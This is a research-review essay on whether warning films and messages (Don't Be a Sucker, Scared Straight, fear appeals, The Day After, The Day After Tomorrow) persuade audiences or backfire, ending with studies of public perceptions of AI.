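The makers of *Don't Be a Sucker* wanted prejudiced viewers to see themselves in Mike, who begins by agreeing with the agitator, and to change their minds when he does. But in all their research, Cooper and Schneider found only one person who felt any attachment to Mike. Many viewers did not know what a Mason was, so they missed the reason for his first doubts. Others despised him for changing his mind twice in a few minutes, or for hardly saying a word to the professor. One called him "just a Charlie McCarthy", after a ventriloquist's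 dummy. Viewers could conclude that only someone as gullible as Mike would fall for an agitator, and that they themselves were safe.

They much preferred a German teacher who keeps mocking Nazi race theory as uniformed men come into his classroom to attack him. His only scene was the most popular in the film, and several viewers identified with him.

Hans was more of a problem. The film-makers meant him as an example to avoid, but they cast Kurt Krueger, a handsome actor whom high school girls recognised more often than anyone else in the film, and gave Hans a pretty wife and two small children to leave behind when he goes to war. One girl recalled that the audience "whistled at the pure German". Many viewers pitied Hans, and some took him to be typical of Nazis. One person in the adult and school interviews said that the film did not show Hans kicking people in the face, and doubted that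 most Germans had done such things.

Cooper and Schneider suspected that this sympathy for Hans had a boomerang effect, making viewers more sceptical about Nazi brutality. They based this on interviews and had no figures to support it, because the experiment's questionnaire could not mention the film. Sympathy may even have helped with another message. Protestants who had seen the film were much less likely to think that Hitler had been good for "pure Germans", and viewers who care about Hans can more easily believe that he lost something.

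An audience can condemn an offence even when the offender is likeable. In May 1930, Peterson and Thurstone asked 240 high school students in Mendota, Illinois, to compare 13 kinds of offender, two at a time, and say which deserved the harsher punishment. A week later the students watched *Street of Chance*, a film about an interesting, likeable gambler. The next morning they judged gamblers much more severely. There was no comparison group, but the students' judgements of the other offenders hardly changed, so the film is the likely cause. Part of the effect remained five months later.

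The most famous example of a villain whom viewers took as a hero is Gordon Gekko, the corporate raider who announces that greed is good in Oliver Stone's film *Wall Street* (1987). Stanley Weiser, who wrote the screenplay with Stone, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Repeat After Me* (2008) that Gekko had become a hero even though he goes to jail in the end. Weiser had made him charming as well as brutal. Over the years, "quite a number" of younger people told Weiser that the film had changed their lives and that they had wanted to be like Gekko.

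Lo (2016), in *The Gordon Gekko Effect*, writes that the performance inspired hundreds, perhaps thousands, of young people to go into finance. The only evidence he gives is Weiser's story, though readers could reasonably take the claim for a research finding because Lo is a finance professor at MIT. Weiser did not count his admirers, and the typical ones he describes include young people who worked for film studios. In a Financial Times recollection relayed by MarketingProfs, Frank Partnoy, later a law professor, says that he saw the film as a mathematics student and that it "actually inspired" him by making Wall Street seem exotic.

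These people may be right about their own lives. But Lo also cites the anthropologist Karen Ho, who found that investment banks began recruiting heavily from elite universities such as Harvard and Princeton in the 1980s. Some of Gekko's admirers would have gone into banking anyway, and nobody knows how many viewers the film put off. The anecdotes also don't show that these admirers misunderstood the film. A student can know that Gekko is a crook who gets caught and still want his money and confidence, which would be a case of wishful identification.

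### Exciting scenes of terrible things

A related complaint is that no film can be truly anti-war, because combat on a screen is exciting whatever the director thinks of it. People usually trace it to a 1973 interview of the French director François Truffaut by the critic Gene Siskel. In *The touch that transcends violence and death*, Siskel reported asking Truffaut why his films had so little killing. Truffaut replied that violence in films was very ambiguous, and that "every film about war ends up being pro-war". When Siskel mentioned Stanley Kubrick's *Paths of Glory*, Truffaut said he thought Kubrick liked violence very much.

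Truffaut was explaining his own taste and offered no evidence about audiences. Siskel came to agree with Truffaut after two weeks of thought, but for a different reason. He decided that *Paths of Glory* condemns the people who run the war more than war itself, and that every war film has heroes, so his argument is partly about identification.

Some anecdotes support Truffaut. In his memoir *Jarhead*, the former US Marine Anthony Swofford recalls how he and other recruits worked themselves up by watching *Apocalypse Now* and *Full Metal Jacket*. Exciting scenes may plausibly also affect viewers more than the sober ones around them. In research that Green and Appel describe, viewers of film excerpts paid closest attention at the most suspenseful points, so a battle may hold their attention better than the funeral that follows it.

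Experiments in Illinois found the opposite, at least for one film. Peterson and Thurstone gave 214 high school students in Paxton a scale of attitudes to war that ran from about 0 to 11, with higher scores for more favourable views. The average fell from 4.33 before *All Quiet on the Western Front* to 3.65 the day after, a large shift towards pacifism. In a separate comparison, the group that saw *Journey's End* and then *All Quiet on the Western Front* showed the largest change, and *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* concludes that two films on the same issue had a cumulative effect. If every war film made viewers more favourable to war, the second should have undone some of the first one's effect.

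The shift did not last in Paxton. Eight months later, Peterson and Thurstone tested 138 of the students again and found them about 0.3 points more favourable to war than before they saw the film. The researchers could not explain this but suspected that other propaganda had reached the town. The result looks like a delayed boomerang effect, but there was no comparison group of Paxton students who had missed the film, so nobody can tell whether the film or other events caused it. At Mooseheart, also in Illinois, the effect faded without reversing. About 570 children who had seen both war films were still slightly less favourable to war after four months, with 22% of the original effect remaining.

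This evidence shows that a film can contain battle scenes and still turn an ordinary teenage audience against war for a while, so Truffaut was wrong to generalize to every war film. It doesn't settle how war films affect adults, or recruits who already want to fight.

### Dangers that belong to other people

Viewers can understand a cautionary tale and still not think it applies to them. Cooper and Schneider hoped that students who watched a film about prejudice ruining Germany would become less prejudiced in their own country. They combined eight answers into a measure of prejudice against black and Jewish people, and students who had seen the film barely differed from those who had not. Among those who had seen it, 38% showed little or no prejudice, compared with 33% of the others, and 13% showed a very high level, compared with 15%.

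The researchers then checked whether the film had failed only with students who missed its point about Germany. Among non-Jewish students who had seen the film, 17% of those who accepted that "Aryans" suffered under the Nazis were highly prejudiced, compared with 13% of those who did not accept it. The difference was not significant, nor was it for the film's two other messages about Germany. Cooper and Schneider called it an "inescapable conclusion" that viewers did not apply the German lesson to America, even when they fully understood it.

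The researchers proposed two reasons for the reversal. Viewers had heard the story of the Nazis so often that they stopped paying attention, and some mistook newly staged scenes for old newsreel footage. Wartime propaganda had also presented Nazis as so evil that Americans could not see themselves in them. The belief that Americans were too sensible to follow a Hitler was also pleasant, which made it harder to give up.

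Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Prejudice may be too persistent for one short film to reduce, wherever the story takes place. To show that the German setting explained the result, the researchers would have needed a second version set in America.

Personal experience helped distance some viewers from the warning. New Yorkers knew soapbox speakers as free entertainment. One viewer said the scene reminded him of Columbus Circle, and another said he stopped to listen to such people on Wall Street only to laugh at them. Green and Appel note that when a story conflicts with people's own experience, they may become critical of it and stop being absorbed in it. Absorption doesn't necessarily make a danger feel remote, since they also cite a study in which the more absorbed people thought more about themselves and the real world.

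Seventy years later, Americans did apply the film to their own country. In August 2017 a two-minute clip of *Don't Be a Sucker* went viral, which Snopes attributes to the comparison it drew between American rhetoric against minorities and the rise of Nazism. But unlike the students of 1947, viewers in 2017 did not have to find the parallel for themselves, because one post that spread the clip said the film taught people not to fall for politicians like Donald Trump.

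## How often do warnings push people the wrong way?

On average, warnings and corrections rarely push people the wrong way. Randomised experiments usually find a small movement in the intended direction, so the complacency that *Don't Be a Sucker* seems to have caused in some students was unusual. The best-documented exceptions come from American programmes meant to keep teenagers away from drugs and crime. Even when the average effect is in the intended direction, some people may still have read the message backwards.

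### The backfire effect

The best-known claim that facts can push people the wrong way comes from the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They ran five experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest and published the results in 2010. Students read a realistic news article in which a public figure made a dubious claim. Some, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected the claim.

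The first article quoted President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war in words that might suggest Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who did not. This is a backfire effect, a boomerang effect in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Among everyone else, 13% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 22% of those who did not.

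Nyhan and Reifler estimated how the effect varied with ideology using this equation:

belief = b0 + b1 × correction + b2 × ideology + b3 × correction × ideology + b4 × knowledge

"Correction" is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the rest, and ideology runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). The effect of the correction on a student is therefore b1 + b3 × ideology. If b3 is large and positive, the correction can reduce the false belief among liberals, increase it among conservatives and make little difference overall. This is roughly what happened. The researchers suggested that people who dislike a correction argue against it in their heads, and may end up with more reasons for their belief than before.

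Nyhan and Reifler's original experiment on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction included only 33 conservatives, split between the two versions of the article. When they ran it again in 2006 with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. A correction about Bush's tax cuts did backfire. Among conservatives, 67% of those who read it thought the cuts had raised government revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not. Liberals largely ignored a correction about stem cell research, but it did not strengthen their false belief. In all, two of the five experiments produced a backfire effect.

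Wood and Porter (2016) later looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, they tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where they most expected resistance, and found no correction that backfired.

Nyhan has since changed his mind about how common the effect is. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and describes how journalists and academics exaggerated the original result into a general claim that facts don't change people's minds. He, Reifler, Wood and Porter also tested a correction of a statement Donald Trump made about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever presidential candidate they supported.

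These experiments are better evidence of people rejecting a message than of people reading it backwards. A paragraph stating that Iraq had no weapons is hard to misunderstand, so a conservative who resists it is rejecting a clear message. Unlike Stephen Colbert's viewers, people who read the corrections didn't have to work out what was meant.

### Opposed groups moving the same way

Factual corrections are also narrower than most warnings, which try to change opinions as well as beliefs. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for boomerang effects on opinions, which they call backlash. In three experiments, two with paid workers on Mechanical Turk and one with a nationally representative sample, they gave people evidence on contested questions such as the minimum wage. They found no backlash, even in conditions that should favour it according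 to theories of motivated reasoning. Their later *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrected eight mistakes in the published article without changing this conclusion.

When people on opposite sides receive the same information, they tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts. This is called parallel updating, and Coppock has since argued that it holds generally. Suppose liberals support a policy at 7 on a ten-point scale and conservatives at 3. If an article moves both groups up by 0.3 points, it has persuaded both, but they are still four points apart. Lasting disagreement is therefore poor evidence that either side has moved the wrong way.

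Parallel updating has limits, and a warning can fail without pushing people the wrong way. Nyhan notes that people may accept a fact and keep their opinion by blaming someone else for it or distrusting its source. Corrections also fade. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. Many people never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read an article from an untrustworthy website that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. Experiments miss this problem because everyone in the treatment group receives the message.

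### Frightening messages

Warnings about AI are more like fear appeals, which try to change behaviour by describing a threat, than like corrections. Critics have long argued that frightened people stop listening or dismiss the message. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, an unrelated one or none.

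The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the outcomes are roughly bell-shaped, a random person who got the frightening message has about a 58% chance (50% would mean no effect) of being closer to the recommended view or behaviour than a random person from the comparison groups. Very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

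Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, audience or recommended behaviour for which fear appeals backfired on average. But the individual studies varied widely, and some had negative results. In a very small study of messages about bulimia, people who were told that asking for help would be hard were less willing to follow the advice than the comparison group, while people who were told it would be easy were much more willing.

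This second message contained efficacy information, the part of a warning that describes what can be done and shows that it works. Researchers distinguish response efficacy (the recommended action reduces the danger) from self-efficacy (the listener can carry it out). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Counting only intentions and behaviour, they found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations.

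| Meta-analysis | Information in the fear appeal | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Either kind of efficacy | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Response efficacy | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Self-efficacy | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the recommended action works seems to help, but reassuring them that they can do it has no clear added benefit. This comparison is mostly between separate studies, which also differed in other ways. Only 15 of the 84 papers varied efficacy information within a single experiment, and only one of those varied the two kinds independently.

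Some researchers are more pessimistic about fear without efficacy. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Only six qualified, and in those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. An older review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that strong fear appeals produced the most defensive reactions when they came with little efficacy information. Both results suggest that a warning without a remedy may have no effect, which is different from a boomerang effect.

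Most of these studies concern personal health, so their averages may not apply to warnings about society. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined were about health. Messages about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while the 11 comparisons on the environment and society averaged only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found a larger effect, 0.24, for the same group of topics, but with a wide margin of error. Even in health, researchers often measure what people intend to do but not what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that article, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got vaccinated against tetanus.

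### The US anti-drug campaign

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign was a US government advertising campaign to discourage teenagers from using drugs. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) evaluated it by surveying a national sample of young people at home four times between 1999 and 2004, with 8,117 interviewed in the first round and 5,126 in the last.

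Most of the evaluators' analyses of the US federal antidrug media campaign found no effect. In one round, though, young people who had seen more of the ads later reported weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and weaker disapproval of it among the people around them. Those who had seen more ads by the third round were also somewhat more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The US government's audit office, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, noted harmful associations over the whole campaign among girls and among children aged about 12 and a half to 13. Overall, exposure had no significant effect on whether young people started using marijuana or whether existing users quit.

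This evidence for a boomerang effect is suggestive at best. The campaign was national, so the evaluators had no randomly assigned unexposed group and had to compare teenagers who remembered more advertising with those who remembered less. They adjusted for many differences between these groups, but teenagers who are already curious about marijuana may pay more attention to advertisements about it. The evaluators also examined several survey rounds, outcomes and subgroups, so some harmful associations could have appeared by chance.

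The evaluators' preferred explanation is that the advertisements made drug use look common. In a passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, they wrote that teenagers' beliefs about other young people's marijuana use might be the link between the advertising and the harm. If the government keeps telling a 13-year-old to resist marijuana, she may understand the message and also reasonably conclude that many people her age are smoking it, which the advertisers did not intend.

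*Peer substance use overestimation among French university students* gives this explanation some support. In this survey, students who remembered seeing many cannabis campaigns in the past month were more likely to overestimate how many students used cannabis, even after the researchers adjusted for the students' own use. But they were also more likely to overestimate tobacco use, and a one-time survey cannot show whether the campaigns caused either mistake.

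Another explanation is reactance, the resentment people feel when someone seems to be restricting their freedom. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results broadly support the theory that controlling language threatens people's sense of freedom, which provokes reactance and makes them harder to persuade, though the studies varied considerably. Reactance is real, but that doesn't show it made teenagers in this campaign try marijuana.

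The campaign's successor, *Above the Influence*, presented staying away from drugs as a way to be independent. In *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use*, Carpenter and Pechmann (2011) found that eighth-grade girls (aged about 13 or 14) used less marijuana in areas of the country with more of this advertising, but boys and older students did not. This fits both explanations, since the new advertisements were less controlling and may have implied less about what other teenagers were doing.

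### Scared Straight

Scared Straight provides much stronger evidence for a boomerang effect, because researchers tested it in randomised trials. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began describing prison life to visiting teenagers, often aggressively, to frighten them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. The documentary had no comparison group, but more than 30 places across the United States copied the programme.

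*'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues) reviewed nine trials of prison visits with 946 participants, almost all male. In the seven trials with official records of later offending that the reviewers could combine, the visits multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.6). If 40 of every 100 similar teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 53 would offend after one.

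In the New Jersey trial, 41% of the young people who attended committed a new offence within six months, compared with 11% of those who did not. Some participating agencies had not followed the random assignment, so that difference may be misleading. When the reviewers left this trial out, the estimate fell to about 1.5 but remained statistically significant. When they searched in 2011, the latest trial they found had appeared in 1992.

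A trial in California shows why measuring attitudes may not be enough. Within a year, police had arrested 81% of the young people who went on the visits, compared with 67% of those who did not. With only 108 people in the trial, that difference could be due to chance. But those who went on the visits did better on all eight measures of attitude, so an evaluator who had used only the attitude questionnaire would have called the programme a success.

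Nobody knows why the visits increased crime. Perhaps some boys took the threats as a dare or admired the prisoners' toughness, or perhaps the boys influenced one another on the trip. The trials did not collect the data needed to tell these explanations apart. A boy who came to admire the prisoners might have read the warning backwards, but one who later committed a crime with a friend he made on the trip need not have misread it. Scared Straight is therefore good evidence that a programme built around a warning can do harm, but not that a reversed reading caused the harm.

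### How reversed readings fit with good averages

Reception studies and persuasion experiments can both be right about the same message, as an invented example shows. Of 100 people who watch a film that warns against something, 30 reverse its meaning and move 0.1 points in the wrong direction on an attitude scale. The other 70 understand it and move 0.2 points in the right direction. The average change is

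(30 × −0.1 + 70 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.11 points in the right direction.

An experimenter who measured the average change in viewers' opinions would report that the film worked, even though interviews would show that almost a third of the audience read it backwards. With changes of these sizes, the average would move the wrong way only if more than two-thirds of viewers read the film backwards. If those viewers kept their existing views, the average could not move the wrong way at all.

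Splitting the audience by politics may not reveal the problem. Suppose these 100 viewers are 50 conservatives and 50 liberals, and 25 of the conservatives and 5 of the liberals reverse the film. On average, the conservatives then move 0.05 points in the right direction and the liberals move 0.17. The two groups seem to be updating in parallel, although 30 people have moved the wrong way. Finer divisions make such a minority easier to detect, and Guess and Coppock's appendix breaks their results down by how extreme people's attitudes were, how important they found the issue and which party they supported.

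A researcher also can't pick out the 30 afterwards and compare them with people who never saw the film, because nobody knows which of those people would have reversed its message, and the 30 probably held different views to begin with. The researcher has to use something measured beforehand, such as prejudice, to predict who will reverse the message, and then compare similar people who did and did not see the film. If the wrong-way shift is 0.1 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,600 of these people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

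### When the minority matters more than the average

If a warning is meant to win a referendum or raise general support for a law, the average change in opinion is a good guide to whether it works, because each person's opinion counts about equally. The 70 viewers who move the right way outweigh the 30 who move the wrong way.

The minority matters more when its members have unusual power. In the invented example, the harm would outweigh the benefit if each of the 30 had more than about 4.7 times as much influence as each of the 70. Such a gap is easy to imagine with a dangerous technology that only a few people can build. A warning that makes a million readers slightly more cautious may still do harm if it gives one capable engineer the idea of building it. People can also have more influence because they talk more. Nyhan points out that the small group of Americans who read a great deal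 of political misinformation may be especially visible in conversations with others.

The minority that a warning pushes the wrong way is sometimes the audience it was meant for. If a cartoon against prejudice makes tolerant readers a little more tolerant and reassures prejudiced ones, its average effect is good, but it has failed at its main task. Actions with lasting consequences also deserve separate attention, because slightly better attitudes among many teenagers do not undo a serious crime by one of them.

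## Did films about nuclear war, climate change and AI work as warnings?

Films about nuclear war and climate change have worked as warnings to a limited extent. Viewers were usually more worried or more willing to act afterward, but the changes were small and often faded within weeks. Most viewers seem to have understood what they were being warned about. There is much less evidence for films about AI, and most of it concerns what people expect AI to be like.

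Most of these studies are also weaker because people chose for themselves whether to see the film. Cooper and Schneider avoided this problem by randomly choosing which students saw *Don't Be a Sucker*. If the audience for a climate film is unusually worried about the climate, the film may have worried them, or worried people may have been more likely to see it. Questioning the same people before and after the film solves that problem, but something else may have changed their minds in between.

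### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of many survivors. About 100 million people watched, according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how audiences received the film. ABC called the film apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". He apparently had in mind officials such as Thomas K. Jones, who had said that everyone would survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

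Both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons expected the film to have a large effect. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of weapons, organised viewing parties to recruit members. Conservatives predicted hysteria. Some doctors cleared their diaries for the next day to help distraught viewers, but the hotlines stayed mostly quiet.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random national telephone surveys conducted before and after *The Day After* on the evening of its broadcast. The researchers found that the film had not transformed people's views of nuclear war or defence. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan, which the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, had not wanted. The film may not have caused this on its own, because ABC followed it with an interview in which the Secretary of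 State, George Shultz, presented the government's policy as the way to prevent such a war.

*The Day After* had more effect on how people felt. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. They apparently still intended to act, even though research on fear appeals suggests that people who feel powerless will give up.

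Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity and controversy around it had contributed to its impact. The film's own effect is hard to measure because comparing viewers with non-viewers leaves out any influence that reached both groups through the news, and comparing everyone before and after includes the effects of other events during a tense month of the Cold War.

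A smaller study, Steyaert's *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), had the same difficulty. Steyaert predicted that viewers would become less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a way out. He questioned 63 students before and after the film, and 316 who had not seen it. Afterwards, viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons. Non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear warfare over time, perhaps because the publicity made them think about it without showing them how terrible it would be. If so, a comparison made only after the broadcast would have exaggerated the film's effect.

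Overpeck also describes a television news programme that followed two families. The Levys supported nuclear deterrence, the Bartons supported a freeze, and both families had joined public demonstrations. Gene Levy called the film "propaganda" and said it had not changed his opinion. The Bartons thought it would shake people out of their complacency. The families agreed that the film opposed deterrence, so neither had read it backwards. In Hall's terms, the Levys' reading was oppositional.

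Overpeck's evidence of lasting effects is anecdotal. Six months after the broadcast, journalists brought together high school students in the New York and Chicago areas to talk about the film. One student expected the nuclear issue to be a major factor in their vote that autumn, partly because of the film. Another said he and his friends thought the film was a "flop" and had soon stopped discussing it.

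### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In Roland Emmerich's disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down a North Atlantic ocean current, which causes an ice age in the northern hemisphere almost at once. Before the film's release, climate scientists disagreed about whether it would help their cause or make the subject look silly.

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) surveyed 1,118 people in six German cities as they entered the cinema and again as they left. Afterwards, 82% said the film's main message was to save the climate in order to avoid a disaster, and only about 10% thought it meant that nobody could do anything. But the share who considered climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7%. Most of those who changed their answer moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose from about 9% to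 11%.

Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers expected slow warming in distant places and then watched New York freeze. They may have doubted what they saw and extended that doubt to climate change in general. The question also did not say how fast or in what way the climate would change, so some people may have been thinking of the film's version when they answered it the second time.

The share of viewers who called effective climate protection expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62% to 71%, and fewer than 3% thought it would overburden the economy. Apparently, an audience can understand a warning and support the remedy while becoming less sure that the danger is real.

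Ticket buyers may differ from other Germans, but that cannot explain why the same people changed their answers within a few hours. Little else is likely to have happened to them in that time, although answering the same question twice can affect the second answer. The researchers had no comparison group because they lacked the time and money. About four weeks later, they reached some of the viewers by telephone and matched 101 of them to their earlier answers. Most of the drop had lasted, at least in this small group of volunteers. Of the 99 who answered the question about probability each time, 48 chose the highest category before the film, 30 just afterwards and 33 on the telephone.

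*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) found a similar pattern among 301 cinema-goers in Norwich, England. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, but they thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetime (the average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale).

The small overall rise in concern reflects about 26% of viewers reporting more concern than before and 12% reporting less, while 61% reported the same amount. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice.

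A month later, Lowe and colleagues held three focus groups with 11 of the viewers. By then, the viewers' sense of urgency had faded. One had wanted to act but said, "I didn't quite know what I could do." Others had trouble telling the science from the fiction. One thought the film was so unreal that people would see the danger as "a million miles away", and another would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

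Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) describes a study by a Cambridge team that used a different design. Andrew Balmford and his colleagues questioned some cinema-goers before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more money on limiting climate change but were less likely to understand the science correctly. Self-selection and repeated questioning are unlikely to explain these differences, because everyone in the study had chosen to see the film and the researchers questioned each person only once.

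The American evidence looks more favourable to the film but depends on a weaker comparison. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) used two national surveys, one a week before the film's release and one about three weeks after. Leiserowitz later summarised his results in an essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*. He reported that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more willing to say they would change their behaviour.

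Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences between the two groups. That helps, but people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate, and those who care more may be likelier to buy a ticket. How much this self-selection matters depends on the audience. In Norwich, only 5% of viewers gave an interest in climate or environmental films as a reason for coming, while in Germany 36% said they were interested in the climate. The figures for concern also come from a few weeks after the release, so they don't measure whether the difference lasted.

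Leiserowitz goes too far in concluding that a film can have social impact "at scale. Period." He estimates that 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, it would have raised national concern by only 1.1 percentage points (0.10 × 11), leaving aside any effect of the publicity on everyone else.

American viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could bring on a new ice age, a claim that Reusswig and colleagues rated as very improbable or false. So some of them may have become more worried about climate change partly because they believed in something that almost certainly won't happen.

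There is also some evidence that the film affected behaviour. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after. Since the increase began before the film was in cinemas, the publicity must have caused at least part of it.

### *The Age of Stupid* and *Don't Look Up*

Films with a more explicit message may attract people who already agree with it. *The Age of Stupid* (2009) combines documentary footage with scenes of an old man in the ruined world of 2055 who asks why people did not save themselves. Its makers wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. *Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later.

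Before the film, 82% of respondents were "very concerned" about climate change, and 62% had donated in the past year to a group that campaigned about it. This left little room for their concern to rise, but some of their other answers changed.

| Viewers who agreed that... | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| They felt motivated to do something about climate change | 90.2% | 95.8% | 91.4% |
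| They could do something to stop it getting worse | 85.7% | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| They did as much as they could | 64.5% | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| It was worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |

By the follow-up, the increases in motivation and in people's sense that they could do something had disappeared, and belief in lobbying had fallen below its starting point. Howell suspects that the drop in belief in lobbying came from a scandal over British politicians' expenses, which broke between the screenings and the follow-up, and not from the film, but she had no comparison group to check this.

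Some changes in behaviour may have outlasted the change in attitudes. At the follow-up, 60% said the film had led them to start or increase at least one of the actions on Howell's list, and 22% said it had made them decide to fly less or not at all on holiday in the long term. But people who support a film's cause may give the film too much credit, and deciding not to fly is easier than following through. A few viewers also reacted in ways the makers did not want. In the questionnaire just after the film, 15% said they felt more confused about what they could do, and 11% felt less convinced that there was any point in cutting their own emissions.

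Howell notes that *The Day After Tomorrow* was better at reaching people who were not especially worried about the climate. That is useful in a warning, although many of those people came for the disasters and learned some bad science. Svoboda (2026), in *Ask a GW Expert*, thinks that Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* improved public understanding but also caused a backlash that continues today. A questionnaire in a cinema foyer could miss such a backlash, which may come mainly from people who never went to see the film.

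Adam McKay's satire *Don't Look Up* (2021) relies more on its audience to identify the real danger. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth, and politicians, journalists and a technology billionaire ignore them, mock them or try to make money from it. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. Viewers who do not make the connection may enjoy a film about stupid politicians and learn nothing about the climate, much as viewers of *Don't Be a Sucker* learned about Germany without applying the lesson to America. Viewers can also apply the story to a different danger, as the physicist Max Tegmark did in a 2023 essay for *Time* that compared the public response to AI with the film. A useful study of *Don't Look Up* would therefore have to ask people what they thought the comet stood for before asking whether they were more worried about that danger.

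### What people expect of AI

Researchers have studied stories about AI more thoroughly than they have studied the audiences for them. In *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found that popular stories often give AI a human body and tend towards extremes of hope and fear. It warned that such stories could distract people from less dramatic problems.

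Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, as in *Her*, a film some technology founders admire, but fear that people will stop needing one another. They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear it will turn on them.

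This analysis shows which stories are available, but not what people take from them. Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal came closer to showing that in *"Scary Robots"* (2019), a nationally representative survey of just over 1,000 people in the UK. When asked to explain what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. The survey also described eight possible futures, one for each hope and fear. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned.

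The survey does not show that films caused any of this, because people also hear about robots from the news and from companies that sell them. It also predates ChatGPT, which has let many people use an AI system without a body. A survey today might find that fewer people equate AI with robots.

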